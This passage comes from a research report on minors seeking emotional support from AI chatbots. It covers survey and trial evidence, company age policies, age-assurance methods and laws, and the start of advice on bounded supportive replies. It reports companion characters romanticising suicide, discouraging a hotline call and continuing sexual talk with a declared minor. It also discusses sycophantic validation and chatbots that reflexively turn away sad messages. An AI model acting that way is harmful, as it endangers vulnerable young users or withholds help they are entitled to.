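| Not lonely | 300 | 60 (20%) | 2,700 | 540 (20%) |
| Whole school | 700 | 300 (43%) | 3,300 | 900 (27%) |

Across the whole school, students who asked a chatbot for support are about 1.6 times as likely to have serious problems as students who didn't. When lonely students are compared only with each other, those who asked a chatbot are no more or less likely to have serious problems, and the same is true among the rest. Statistical adjustment makes the same kind of comparison, between students who are alike on whatever the researchers measured.

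In Ontario, the researchers adjusted for demographics, loneliness, how much students felt they mattered to others, and use of AI for schoolwork, which reduced the ratio from 1.98 to 1.26. With a rate of 29.2% in the comparison group, a ratio of 1.26 would mean that about 37% of those who asked had serious problems, instead of 57.7%. Differences in the measured characteristics therefore account for roughly three-quarters of the excess.

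The remaining 26% cannot be attributed to the chatbot either, because adjustment removes only the influence of what the researchers measured, and they did not measure bullying or trouble at home. These could matter a great deal. MindSite News' *1 in 8 Youth Turn to AI for Mental Health* reports that the heaviest users in a US survey included young people who had been bullied, felt put down by their parents or had experienced violence at home. Bullying may make a boy anxious and also lead him to turn to a chatbot, and adjusting for loneliness would account for only part of that.

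Adjustment can also hide real harm. If long evenings with a chatbot made some students lonelier and the loneliness made them anxious, comparing only equally lonely students would miss that effect. A benefit can also look like harm. If distressed students ask for support more often and the chatbot calms them a little, a survey would still show that students who ask are worse off than those who don't. The Ontario figures are compatible with harm, no effect or a modest benefit.

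The findings are still useful to an operator, because a warning sign doesn't have to be a cause. Kamilla Bonnesen, who led the analysis, suggests that asking AI for emotional support may be a sign that a young person needs more human connection. The link was about as strong in younger students as in older ones. But 42% of the students who asked for support scored below the cut-off, so a chatbot that treated every such request as a symptom would often be wrong.

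Students in the survey who used AI more for schoolwork also had somewhat more emotional problems, so the link is not limited to emotional conversations. Nagata and colleagues found a different pattern in older groups. In one study of young adults, those who used AI for emotional support had more depression and anxiety, while those who used it to learn and explore had less of both and were less lonely. Young adults choose what to learn about, whereas an Ontario pupil who relies on AI for schoolwork may be struggling at school, which is distressing in itself.

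The Jed Foundation (2026), a US nonprofit that works to prevent youth suicide, has released preliminary results from the school survey of more than 5,500 students that NPR covered. The survey ran from October 2025 to April 2026. Students who used AI for emotional support, for companionship or when they had difficult feelings tended to have poorer mental health, more loneliness and more past suicidal thoughts and behaviour. The foundation hasn't said how large these differences are, and all the students attended schools enrolled in its programmes.

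The Jed Foundation says the results have "potentially profound implications" for mental health, but students with a history of suicidal thoughts may well have had them before they first used a chatbot. Nearly three in five students had used AI when they felt sad, stressed or lonely, but neither this figure nor the one NPR later reported shows how many asked for comfort.

The survey by Surgo Health, a company that analyses health data, and The Jed Foundation asked what using AI for mental health was like. Many respondents were adults. The Jed Foundation's *AI can be a bridge to care* reports that young people were two to three times as likely to have used generative AI for their mental health if their caregivers had not supported them when they asked for help, or if they hadn't known they could get professional help. Users also reported more trouble with cost and transport. These barriers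 most affected boys, Black and Hispanic youth, and younger respondents.

The Jed Foundation's *Youth Mental Health in the AI Era* (2026) reports that many users felt better soon after talking to AI, but that this relief did not consistently lead to a good experience over time. Neutral or bad experiences were more common when AI replaced care than when it added to other support. Chatbots may work badly as a replacement, or people who can't get care may have harder lives and be less satisfied with anything. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

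Surgo Health sorted young people into groups by how they used AI, and its most useful result for designers may be that heavy users had different reasons for using it. One group, 9% of the sample, used AI heavily to cope and connect because support from people fell short. Another 10% used it even more often, mainly to learn and create, and were optimistic about it. An operator that measured only how much people used its product could not tell these two groups apart.

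### Which came first

Researchers who question the same people twice can test whether distress at the start predicts later chatbot use, after accounting for how much people already used chatbots. They can also test whether chatbot use at the start predicts later distress, after accounting for how distressed people already were.

The only evidence on minors is a study of Chinese adolescents, which Nagata and colleagues describe in their review. Anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI, but dependence did not predict later worsening of mental health. Distress predicted dependence partly because distressed adolescents used AI to escape their feelings and to feel connected.

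This is the best available reason to think that in minors the distress usually comes first, but it is weaker as evidence that chatbots do no harm. An adolescent can depend on AI for essays alone, without asking it for comfort. Questionnaires given months apart will also miss changes in mood that last only a day or two after a conversation. An average can hide opposite effects, with some adolescents getting better and others worse.

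The results in adults are less consistent. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months. When the researchers measured loneliness with a single question about emotional isolation, people who used social chatbots more became lonelier. When they used a broader and more stable measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a loss of connection.

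Both results could be true. A broad measure covers friends, family and community, which change slowly, while feelings of isolation can change faster. But a single question about isolation is also a noisier measure, and the researchers call their analyses exploratory and urge caution. Because the result depends on the measure used, it should not be the basis for policy.

*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a companion chatbot service, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. It does not report separate results for minors, so it belongs with the evidence on adults. Heavy use at the start did not directly predict wellbeing a year later. The two were linked indirectly, because heavy users tended to remain heavy users, and those who still used the chatbots heavily at the second survey had slightly lower wellbeing.

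The size of this indirect link is the product of its steps. For one measure of use, how far chatbots had become part of daily life, it was −0.03 standard deviations, enough to move an average person from the 50th percentile of wellbeing to about the 49th. For companionship and for sharing personal matters, it was −0.02.

Zhang and colleagues argue that chatbots lower wellbeing by replacing time with other people. Heavier users spent less time with others in person (−0.17), and people who spent less time with others had lower wellbeing (0.14). The product of these two coefficients is again about −0.02. But the order of events is uncertain because the measures of chatbot use, time with people and wellbeing used here all come from the second survey. The numbers would look the same if people became depressed, stopped going out and then used chatbots more. Nearly two-thirds of the original participants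 did not answer the second survey, and the users whom chatbots helped or harmed most may be among them.

In *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*, Suh, Hadley and Saha (2026) asked 114 adults why they used AI, then measured problematic chatbot use a year later, meaning use that people find hard to regulate and that interferes with the rest of life. All the motives predicted it, even wanting to learn or get things done. What people used AI for explained more of the link between motives and problematic use than how often they used it. The people most at risk were those who had come to use AI to manage their feelings.

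The questionnaire on problematic use includes turning to AI to relieve helplessness or anxiety, so people who use AI for emotional support will score higher on it almost by definition, whether or not the habit harms them. Suh and colleagues also measured emotional use and problematic use in the same survey, so this part of their result doesn't show which came first. Both limitations make the result weaker evidence for worrying about a homework assistant that gradually becomes a confidant.

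There is stronger evidence that distress leads people to use chatbots than that chatbot use causes distress. Both could be true, since a lonely teenager could turn to a chatbot, see friends a little less and then have more reason to turn to it again. Nobody has measured such a loop in minors. Maheux, who led the study of minors' keystrokes, has called for research that follows young people over time to settle the question, according to Contemporary Pediatrics (2026). Thao Ha, a psychologist at Arizona State University, is recruiting for one such study and plans to follow 300 adolescents and their romantic partners for 18 months, using phone data and self-reports.

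### Randomised trials

In a randomised trial, researchers use chance to decide which participants get the chatbot. The two groups should then start out similar on average in loneliness, bullying and anxiety, and in characteristics no one measured, so a later difference between them is evidence of the chatbot's effect.

In *The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress*, Feng, Tian and colleagues (2025) gathered 31 such trials, with 29,637 adolescents and young adults, and could pool the results of 26. In the 21 trials that measured distress, the chatbot groups ended up, on average, 0.35 standard deviations less distressed than the control groups. The average chatbot user finished less distressed than about 64% of the control group. On a questionnaire with a standard deviation of 5 points, the difference would be less than 2 points.

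| Outcome | Difference in standard deviations | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Depression | −0.43 | −0.62 to −0.23 |
| Stress | −0.41 | −0.50 to −0.31 |
| Anxiety | −0.37 | −0.58 to −0.17 |
| Life satisfaction and wellbeing | 0.12 | 0.03 to 0.21 |
| Positive mood | 0.03 | −0.15 to 0.21 |

The chatbots reduced bad feelings more than they increased good ones. These results are respectable for a cheap app, but they are less impressive than they look, for several reasons.

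How much benefit a trial finds depends largely on what the control group got. Many trials compared the chatbot with a waiting list or with reading material such as an e-book, and chatbots did better than both. Feng and colleagues found no significant difference in trials that compared chatbots with an active alternative, such as people's usual care. A chatbot may well help someone who would otherwise get nothing, but the trials don't show that it adds much to other help.

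The trials were also weak. Feng and colleagues rated 25 of the 31 at high risk of bias. Participants knew whether they had a chatbot, and most trials relied on self-reported symptoms, so people who expected to improve may have reported that they had. In 17 trials, more than a fifth of the chatbot group dropped out. If the people who quit were mostly those who felt no better, the results for those who stayed would make the chatbot look more helpful than it was. Feng and colleagues rated the certainty of their evidence as low or very low.

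Some of the trials may also have included no minors. A trial qualified if most participants were between 15 and 39, if their average age fell in that range, or if the researchers described them as adolescents and young adults. A trial of 30-year-olds could therefore count. The article doesn't state how many trials enrolled anyone under 18.

Only three of the 31 trials tested a chatbot that generates its own text. Most tested chatbots that followed fixed rules or picked from prewritten answers. Feng and colleagues found the largest reduction in overall distress for generative chatbots, but that estimate came from only two of the three trials. For depression, the estimate for generative chatbots was too uncertain to show whether they had any effect. Feng and colleagues conclude that nobody yet knows how well generative chatbots work for mental health.

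A newer review covered only generative AI. Høgsdal, Kyrrestad and Kaiser (2026), in *Generative AI in Youth Mental Health Apps*, searched for studies of people aged 11 to 24 published up to November 2025 and found five, two of them randomised trials. In China, 657 people either used a companion bot inside the social media app Douyin or were put on a waiting list. In South Korea, 75 people used a to-do app with or without Moa, a chatbot meant to reduce procrastination. The Korean trial isolates the chatbot's effect unusually well, because both groups used the same app. In both trials, though, the average age was between 20 and 21.

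The only study in the review that focused on minors followed 116 students aged 10 to 18 who used Alongside, the wellbeing app for schools, and measured their distress, depression, anxiety and loneliness after one and three months. It was not randomised and had no comparison group. Students tend to open a wellbeing app when they feel worse than usual, and many would feel better a month later without it, so a study like this can't show that the app caused any improvement.

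None of the five studies systematically looked for harm, which Høgsdal and colleagues say may be the only reason none was reported. Even if a careful search had found no harm among 116 students, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 3/*n*, where *n* is the number of students. That is about 2.6%, or one student in 39.

One experiment resembles ordinary emotional use of a general-purpose chatbot, but its participants were adults. In 2024, Chandra and colleagues assigned 89 people to talk to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini or Pi for at least ten minutes a day for five weeks about topics such as stress and personal struggles, while 60 others carried on as usual. Suh and colleagues, who later recontacted the participants, report that the assigned users grew more attached to the AI and found it more empathetic, but that neither group reported becoming more dependent on it. Five weeks is short,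 and adults paid to discuss their feelings on a schedule are quite different from a 14-year-old who chooses to do so late at night.

### Why results for therapeutic apps do not carry over

The review by Feng and colleagues included only chatbots whose main purpose was to relieve distress or promote healthy behaviour, which excluded general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT. The reduction of 0.35 standard deviations it found therefore cannot be used as a rough estimate of how ChatGPT affects a sad teenager.

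The chatbots in the trials differ from general-purpose chatbots in ways that probably affect the result. In 21 of the 31 trials, the chatbot used cognitive behavioural therapy, in which people learn to test gloomy predictions and face what they avoid. Such a chatbot would give a student who avoids revision an exercise in starting it. A general-purpose chatbot might suggest the same exercise or agree that the teacher is unreasonable, depending on how the student phrases the question. Designers can read all of a scripted chatbot's answers before any user does, which is impossible with a model that writes new text each time.

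Trial participants also sign up knowing that they will use a mental health tool, whereas many minors first come to a general-purpose chatbot for help with homework. A structured programme has sessions that end, but a student can keep asking a general-purpose chatbot for reassurance all night.

The main chat in the Alongside app uses Anthropic's Claude, which minors might also use for homework. The app adds fixed rules, automatic risk detection and human oversight, and a study of the app tests all of these together with the model. Evidence that the app works therefore wouldn't show whether Claude works on its own.

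The same caution applies to evidence of harm. People use Character.AI largely for characters and role-play, and harm among its most devoted users is weak evidence of harm to pupils who send a homework assistant one message a month about feeling unhappy.

### The case for benefit

The best argument for letting chatbots respond to minors' feelings is that some minors, such as a girl whose parents brushed her off when she asked for help, may have nobody else to turn to at that moment. Hopelab's *Lessons From The Field AI Emotional Support* (2026) argues that AI tools matter most to struggling young people who face barriers to care. Ha and colleagues agree that chatbots may help teenagers who are rural, disabled or LGBTQIA+ or who have little access to counselling, though their article in *The Lancet Child & Adolescent Health* is mostly a warning. Arizona State University's *AI companionship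 poses risks for teen development, study shows* summarises the article.

The trials' main weakness, their comparison of chatbots with a waiting list, gives this argument some support. Although the comparison is a poor test of whether a chatbot is as good as a counsellor, it fairly tests whether a chatbot is better than no help, which is the alternative for some minors. There is also some evidence of short-term relief from outside the apps. Suh and colleagues cite experiments in which talking to an AI companion temporarily reduced loneliness, especially when people felt heard.

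Høgsdal and colleagues describe a study in which 123 adolescents compared ChatGPT's responses with those of mental health professionals. The adolescents were more likely to recommend ChatGPT's responses, which they found more precise, better structured and friendlier.

Sceptics can reply that many of these minors have other support, as nearly all the students who used AI for support in the English survey did. For them, the comparison is between a chatbot and a friend, a parent or a school counsellor, and the trials show no clear gain over those. Sceptics can add that liking an answer is weak evidence that it helped, and that brief relief could delay a conversation that would have helped for longer. Laura Erickson-Schroth, the Jed Foundation's chief medical officer, makes the related complaint that general-purpose tools often serve as endpoints rather than as pathways to caring adults or professionals.

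That last objection is about design more than about chatbots as such. A chatbot can calm a student and also help her work out what to say to her mother. Researchers could test whether chatbots that do this get more minors to talk to someone, and the results would be more useful to designers than another survey of user satisfaction.

### The case for harm

Ha and colleagues describe two ways in which chatbots might harm adolescents, one of which they call "relational displacement". Adolescents learn to handle conflict and see another person's side by having awkward conversations with friends, family and partners, and they miss that practice when they talk to a chatbot instead. Young people gave the researchers examples, such as a teenager who looks for a chatbot's approval after a fight with a partner, or one who asks AI rather than a classmate about homework.

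Ha and colleagues also worry that adolescents who get used to a chatbot, which answers at once and nearly always approves, may expect the same of a boyfriend or a best friend and take an ordinary delay or disagreement as rejection. They suggest that this could leave adolescents more vulnerable to dating violence and mental health problems.

Both mechanisms are plausible, but there is little evidence for either in minors. The article's argument rests on examples from teenagers, with no measured outcomes. The Character.AI results fit displacement, but the effect is tiny and the order of events is unclear. Most minors also spend little time seeking emotional support from chatbots. In the keyboard study, those who sought help with sadness or anxiety did so on only a few days, on average, which leaves plenty of time for friends, including disagreements with them. Some young people also use chatbots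 to prepare for a hard conversation, which may make them more likely to have it.

A small average decline in wellbeing can include a large loss for a few users. If one user in 50 lost a full standard deviation of wellbeing and the other 49 lost nothing, the average would fall by 0.02 standard deviations, about what Zhang and colleagues found. Losing a full standard deviation could take someone from the middle of the range to the bottom sixth. The same average could also come from everyone losing an amount too small to notice. Averages alone don't distinguish these cases, which call for very different responses from designers.

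Harm may be concentrated among a small number of users. Surgo Health's group of emotionally reliant heavy users is small, and MindSite News describes it as the group becoming most dependent on AI and possibly the one AI serves worst. Nagata and colleagues describe a survey of 1,003 young adults in which people at elevated risk of psychosis had more than twice the odds of using generative AI intensively. They were also more likely to have conversations with it that touched on paranoid or grandiose beliefs, and a model that tends to agree with users could strengthen those beliefs. Families have also sued over teenagers' deaths.

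These groups were already in trouble, so their heavy use may be a symptom, and lawsuits can't be used to estimate how often harm occurs. But designers don't need to know that chatbots cause most of this distress before taking precautions for the users most likely to experience it. However, a chatbot that turns away every sad message to protect one student in 50 also turns away students who have nobody else to ask.

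## Deciding whether to admit minors, and telling who is one

Most popular chatbots set a minimum age of 13, but many children start before then. In Common Sense Media's 2026 census, nearly half of 9- to 12-year-olds had used a chatbot or companion, and NPR reports that nearly three-quarters of children had done so by age 13. Whatever minimum age an operator sets, some of its users will probably be younger. The operator has to decide whether to allow minors to have open-ended conversations at all, and then how much effort to put into identifying users who are too young.

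### Exclusion: Character.AI and the schools

Character.AI used to accept American users from the age of 13. On 29 October 2025, it announced that under-18s would lose open-ended chat (Nolan, 2025, *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*). Until the ban began on 25 November, the company limited users it believed were minors to two hours a day. EMARKETER's *Character AI cuts off chatbot access for minors amid safety push* reports that the company judged age from the type of character a person chose to talk to. Under the ban, minors could still reread old chats, generate images and play interactive "Stories".

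Fewer than 10% of Character.AI's roughly 20 million monthly users had said they were under 18, according to *After teen death lawsuits, Character.AI will restrict chats for under-18 users* (Edwards, 2025). The ban therefore covered at most about 2 million declared minors, plus an unknown number who had lied about their age.

Character.AI still filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, after the ban. The Character.AI Team's *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) attributes the filing to "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". The bankruptcy is weak evidence that excluding minors ruins a companion business, because the lawsuits came before the ban and users had other complaints. 404 Media's *Lobotomized Character AI Is Showing What AI Enshittification Looks Like* describes users angry about advertisements, tighter usage limits and a worse model as well as age checks.

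Character.AI is due to continue under a new owner. The winning bidder for the app is Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (The Character.AI Team, 2026). *Character.AI reaches a deal to sell what's left of its brand* (Dent, 2026) calls the buyer a mystery company. *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (The News International, 2026) reports that the deal includes 21 million user accounts and that state regulators are objecting to it ahead of a December court hearing. Banning minors from new chats doesn't remove what they have already confided, so an operator that excludes them should also decide when to delete their old conversations, and give them time to save copies first.

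Schools can exclude minors too. Education Week's *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?* (2026) reports that the two largest US school districts announced bans on student use of generative AI in September. New York City's ban covers elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles's moratorium covers all students. Districts have little control over pupils' own phones late at night, when many of the conversations covered in this report take place. If a ban also removes tutoring tools whose transcripts teachers can read, pupils who keep using chatbots will do so where school staff can't see them.

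### A separate teenage mode: OpenAI, Google and Meta

OpenAI admits minors from the age of 13. Since August 2026 it has placed them in a separate version of its chatbot, which it describes in *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). Users enter this version if they give an age between 13 and 17 or if OpenAI's software estimates that they are under 18. This version restricts content about self-harm, eating disorders, violence and sex, and reminds users to take breaks. It also guides pupils who seem to be avoiding an assignment to work through it in steps.

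Parents can link their account to a teenager's, set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable and receive alerts in some high-risk situations, but they cannot read the conversations. Bonifacic (2026) reports in *ChatGPT's stricter teen mode starts rolling out today* that OpenAI will try to enrol all young users automatically. This matters because few teenagers would choose the stricter version themselves.

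In 2025 Google began opening Gemini to children under 13 whose parents manage their accounts through Family Link, its parental-control service. Meta has different rules for minors' access to companion and general-purpose chatbots. In January 2026 it announced that it would suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters while it built a new version, but it left its general assistant open to them.

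All of this depends on knowing who is a minor. ABC News' *Social media companies are trying harder to know which users are kids* (2026) describes this as essential to the child safety measures that Meta, Google and others are expanding. Even then, a teenage mode helps only if the model gives better replies when the system prompt includes the user's age.

### Adults only: Anthropic

Anthropic's consumer terms require people who use Claude directly to be at least 18. In *Protecting the well-being of our users* (2025), the company says that users must confirm this when they sign up. A classifier flags conversations for review when a user says they are a minor, and Anthropic disables accounts that it confirms belong to minors. Other companies may build products for minors on Claude if they add safeguards, as Alongside does for schools.

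This rule puts designers in an awkward position. When a 16-year-old writes "my mum would kill me if she knew", she reveals that she is probably a minor, which the model has to take into account to reply well. If the service closes her account in response, she loses the conversation at a bad moment and learns to say less about herself next time. An adults-only service should therefore answer her message and point her to help before it enforces the rule.

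An adults-only service still needs a good way of replying to minors, because some will get in. The age rule changes how many minors use the service, and possibly who is legally responsible, but the service still needs the other protections.

### Would teenagers be safer outside?

The argument that no safe version exists yet is strongest for companion chatbots. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son died by suicide following months of intimate conversations with its characters. Soon afterwards, reporters at Futurism found many characters on the service devoted to suicide. Harrison Dupré (2026) recalls in *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt* that some claimed to offer suicide prevention but romanticised suicide in role-play, and that one discouraged a tester from contacting a hotline. At the time, Character.AI described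 itself as safe for users aged 13 and over.

Knowing the user's age does not guarantee safety either. Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, analysed 3,930 Reddit posts that a language model had classed as probably written by 13- to 17-year-olds. One user reported that a character continued with sexual language and unwanted contact after being told that the user was underage.

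Karandeep Anand, Character.AI's chief executive when it announced the ban, similarly says in BusinessGhana's *Character AI is ending its chatbot experience for kids* that open-ended chats are "probably not the path or the product to offer" to under-18s. Common Sense Media rates AI companions as an unacceptable risk for anyone under 18, according to Hwb, the Welsh government's education website.

The argument against excluding minors is that a lonely teenager who loses one service will find another with fewer protections, or return to the same one with a false birthday. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026) reports that signing up to Character.AI with a false age is easy and that, anecdotally, young people still get in. They could then be worse off than before, because the service treats them as adults. But none of these sources followed excluded teenagers to find out how many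 moved to a worse service, how many lied about their age and how many stopped.

Some teenagers seem to have welcomed being pushed off open-ended chat. *Character.AI will offer interactive ‘Stories’ to kids instead of open-ended chat* quotes a self-described teenager who was angry about the ban but glad that "my addiction might be over finally". Others, in posts that Namvarpour and colleagues collected, accepted limits on sexual content but objected to losing everything else. One said the app had helped them manage their mental health. They wanted narrower restrictions and time to adjust.

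Ambrose (2026) argues against blanket bans in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, written for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a US think tank. Ambrose says bans cut children off from useful tools and prefers parental controls and safeguards aimed at documented harms. The experts Neugnot-Cerioli consulted were also more confident in systems with a clear purpose than in ones that drift into substituting for relationships.

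Excluding minors from open-ended companion chat therefore looks justified for now, because the documented failures are serious and the product's main purpose is the relationship that causes the concern. A ban on general-purpose chatbots is much harder to defend. Many minors use the same chatbot for schoolwork and for comfort, so a ban would also take away a great deal of ordinary help. Replying well may be a better way to handle the risky conversations.

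### What happens when a companion is withdrawn

Do, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Disrupted Companionship*, collected 30 cases in which a company altered or ended people's relationship with an AI companion, including Character.AI's ban on minors. Nineteen cases had enough Reddit activity to measure the reaction. The researchers used classifiers to find expressions of distress in about 7.1 million posts and comments, from 90 days before each change to 14 days after it.

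Their statistical model extends each forum's earlier trend past the day of the change and measures how far the actual posts jump from it. Three unrelated forums, about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa, help to filter out shifts that were happening anyway. On average, the odds that a post expressed anxiety immediately rose by 10.1%, stress by 5.8% and suicidal feelings by 11.5%. If 2% of posts had expressed suicidal feelings before, about 2.2% would afterwards. The 95% interval for the suicidal-feelings result runs from a 1% fall in the odds to a 25% rise.

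The kind of change mattered more. When a company removed something that sustained the relationship, such as a model or a form of conversation, the immediate change in the odds of suicidal expression was about 1.46 times as large as when it left the relationship intact. For loneliness, the immediate change in the odds was 1.49 times as large when the company offered no practical help with the transition, such as a way to export chats, as when it did.

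There are good reasons not to read these results as effects on teenagers. Reddit users who join a companion's forum are probably more attached to it than most users, many are adults, and nobody checked their health. Do and colleagues generally included a change only if it had ended access completely or provoked a documented backlash. The classifiers also rely on words and short phrases. Character.AI's ban followed lawsuits over suicides, so users discussing the reasons for it would mention suicide even if they felt fine. One measure moved in the opposite direction, as language about grief became more positive after the more disruptive changes.

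Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *"Death" of a Chatbot*, analysed about 800 posts from five forums for users of AI companions. Users who spoke of their companion as a person tended to describe more intense grief at losing it. Those who thought the loss was reversible often kept trying to restore the companion, sometimes on another service. Those who ended the relationship themselves showed more sense of closure. The researchers call Character.AI's ban "much-needed", though several users described it as "absolute hell".

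Younger children can also react strongly. Do and colleagues cite research on Moxie, a companion robot for 5- to 10-year-olds, whose shutdown distressed children and burdened their families. They also cite an experiment in which people felt less loss when they were warned before an AI conversation ended.

An operator that removes minors should therefore tell them the date, say plainly that the decision is final, let them save what they want and suggest people they can talk to. Character.AI gave nearly four weeks' notice and kept old chats readable, which was better than what most of the companies in the study did. None of this is a reason to admit minors to companions in the first place, because keeping them out from the start prevents the attachments that removal would break.

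### Finding out who is a minor

Age assurance covers every method of finding out whether a user is a minor, from asking for a date of birth to checking a passport. Operators usually begin with the cheapest method and ask for more evidence only when they have doubts about the user's age.

Entering a birthday takes users almost no effort, but they can enter a false one just as easily. Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, found in 2022 that about a third of 8- to 17-year-olds with a social media profile had an account registered as an adult's. Almost all the errors are minors recorded as adults, since few adults pretend to be minors.

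Age prediction estimates a user's age from how they use the service. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* lists general topics of conversation, the times of day someone uses the chatbot and how long the account has existed. The prediction can override a stated birthday, and it can change, so an adult may suddenly be switched to the teenage mode. OpenAI began rolling out age prediction in January 2026. It acknowledges that the method is "not perfect" but gives no error rates on its help page.

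The classifier that Namvarpour and colleagues used gives a rough idea of how accurately a service could identify minors. In a check of 1,000 Reddit posts, it found 74% of those by apparent teenagers and wrongly flagged about 1.6% of the rest, a rate calculated from the accuracy figures. On a service with a million users, of whom 10% are minors, it would miss 26,000 minors and flag 14,400 adults, so about one flagged user in six would be an adult. A commercial system has more clues than a single post, but its users may be trying to fool it. Even the 74% is uncertain, because the Reddit test had no verified ages to check against.

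Face estimation software estimates a person's age from a live picture. When the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested several programs in 2024, the most accurate was wrong by an average of 3.1 years on a set of visa photographs. If errors of that size followed a bell curve centred on the true age, about 40% of 17-year-olds would pass as 18. An operator could require users to look at least 25, and only about 2% of 17-year-olds would pass. But about 90% of 20-year-olds would fail too and need another way to prove their age. Programs tuned to teenagers may do better, though none can reliably tell a 17-year-old from an 18-year-old by face.

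An identity check compares a government document with the user's face. It is the most accurate of these methods if the document is genuine and belongs to the person showing it, but it also requires the most from users. To leave ChatGPT's teenage mode, users send a company called Persona a selfie, an identity document or both, depending on the country. According to OpenAI, Persona deletes the images within seven days and passes on only a date of birth or an estimated age. Deletion matters because thieves target such images. In October 2025, the chat service Discord said that attackers might have obtained identity photos of about 70,000 users from an outside contractor.

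A parent-linked account relies on an adult to confirm the child's age. It works well for families who already discuss chatbots, but badly for a teenager who turned to one because she could not talk to her parents. Most parents in Pew's survey disapproved of teenagers getting emotional support from chatbots, so many would probably refuse permission if the operator asked. The method has no useful error rate because the result depends on whether the adult is really the parent and is honest.

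| Method | What the user gives up | Minors it tends to miss | People it wrongly restricts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated birthday | A date | Anyone willing to lie | Almost nobody |
| Age prediction | Analysis of conversations and habits | Those who write like adults or share a parent's account | Adults with teenage interests or schoolwork, such as teachers |
| Face estimation | A live image of the face | Those who look older | Young-looking adults and people without a camera |
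| Identity check | Name, birth date and photograph | Those who borrow a document | Adults without papers, or afraid to attach their name to private chats |
| Parent-linked account | A parent's details and some control | Those who open a separate account | Teenagers whose parents refuse or cannot help |

The harm from misjudging a user's age depends on how the operator treats minors. An adult mistaken for a minor gets a more cautious chatbot until she proves her age if the operator has a teenage mode, but loses the conversation if it bans minors. A minor mistaken for an adult gets adult settings in both cases. Some people will also leave rather than submit to an age check. One user in Namvarpour and colleagues' collection quit when a service asked for a face scan, fearing hackers and exposure.

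For emotional support requests, a designer can avoid much of this problem, because replies that are warm without posing as a friend, and that suggest talking to someone, suit most adults as well as teenagers. An operator can reply this way to everyone whose age it hasn't confirmed, and save intrusive checks for things that must be limited to adults, such as sexual role-play. The 26,000 missed minors in the example would then still get a suitable reply when they wrote about being lonely.

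### What the law requires

Legislators disagree about whether to make operators check users' ages. In *Mandate age checks on AI chatbots to protect minors*, published in Singapore's *Straits Times*, Koh (2026) argues for compulsory checks. Ambrose considers age verification one of the ineffective ideas that lawmakers have copied from social media policy. By August 2026, Ambrose had counted nearly 100 chatbot safety bills in US states.

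California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, has been in force since January 2026. It sets duties towards users the operator knows are minors but does not require operators to check everyone's age, which gives a careless company a reason not to find out who is a minor. From January 2027, a second California law, AB 1043, requires operating systems to ask for a user's age when someone sets up a device and to pass an age range to apps. The age is still only what someone types in, though a parent setting up a child's first phone may be more truthful than the child.

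US Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act in October 2025. It would bar minors from AI companions and require chatbot operators to verify users' ages. The bill will lapse if it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

The UK's Online Safety Act has required strong age checks for pornography since July 2025, including pornography that a chatbot generates. It also covers chatbots on services where users share content, such as characters they have made, with each other. It doesn't ban minors from using companion chatbots. In March 2026 the government opened a consultation on children's lives online that included possible restrictions on their use of chatbots.

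The EU's AI Act sets no minimum age for chatbots. In November 2025 the European Parliament passed a non-binding resolution calling for a minimum age of 16 for AI companions and social media, with younger teenagers allowed if their parents agree.

Australia regulates by type of content. Since March 2026, industry codes registered by eSafety, the national online safety regulator, have required operators to check users' ages before their chatbots provide sexual material or certain other content unsuitable for children. An operator can still let a 15-year-old use its chatbot to get help with chemistry or talk about a bad day, as long as it blocks the restricted material.

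## Writing a supportive reply that keeps its limits

Whatever an operator's age policy, some minors will tell its chatbot about an awful day. In a supportive-but-bounded reply, the chatbot responds warmly to the feeling and points the minor towards people who could help. It does not pose as a friend or therapist, and it never promises to be always available. It can acknowledge the feeling, ask one question, suggest one small step, say what it is and name a person to talk to, though few replies need all of these.

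### What goes into the reply

Suppose a 14-year-old boy writes that his friends went to the cinema without him and that he found out from their photos. A reply could be as short as this:

> Finding out from the photos must have stung. Do you know if they planned it, or did they just end up there? If you find one of them easy to talk to, you could ask what they're doing this weekend.

The opening sentence acknowledges the feeling, using a detail the boy supplied. If he feels brushed off, he has little reason to answer the question that follows. Acknowledgement is a mistake when it becomes agreement with a conclusion. "They sound like terrible friends" is a judgement based on one side of a quarrel, and sycophancy makes such a reply likely. Neugnot-Cerioli reports that experts on adolescence worried about validation that never has consequences, because teenagers learn partly from friends who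 disagree with them. Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* adds that an empathetic tone can hide how limited these systems are. Both are reasons to keep the acknowledgement short, but leaving it out would make the reply colder without making it more competent.

A question helps because the same message can come from very different problems. The boy may have missed a group chat, or his friends may be dropping him. A question is useful if its answer would change the next reply. "Do you want to tell me more?" fails that test, and ending every message with it mainly keeps him typing. Asking three questions at once feels like a form, and he will probably answer only the easiest.

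Any step the chatbot suggests has to be small enough to take that evening. A ten-point plan for rebuilding a friendship gives an unhappy boy too many chances to fail. The chatbot can also make a step too easy by writing his whole message to the friend for him, which leaves him nothing to practise. Sometimes no step is needed, because he only wanted to tell someone.

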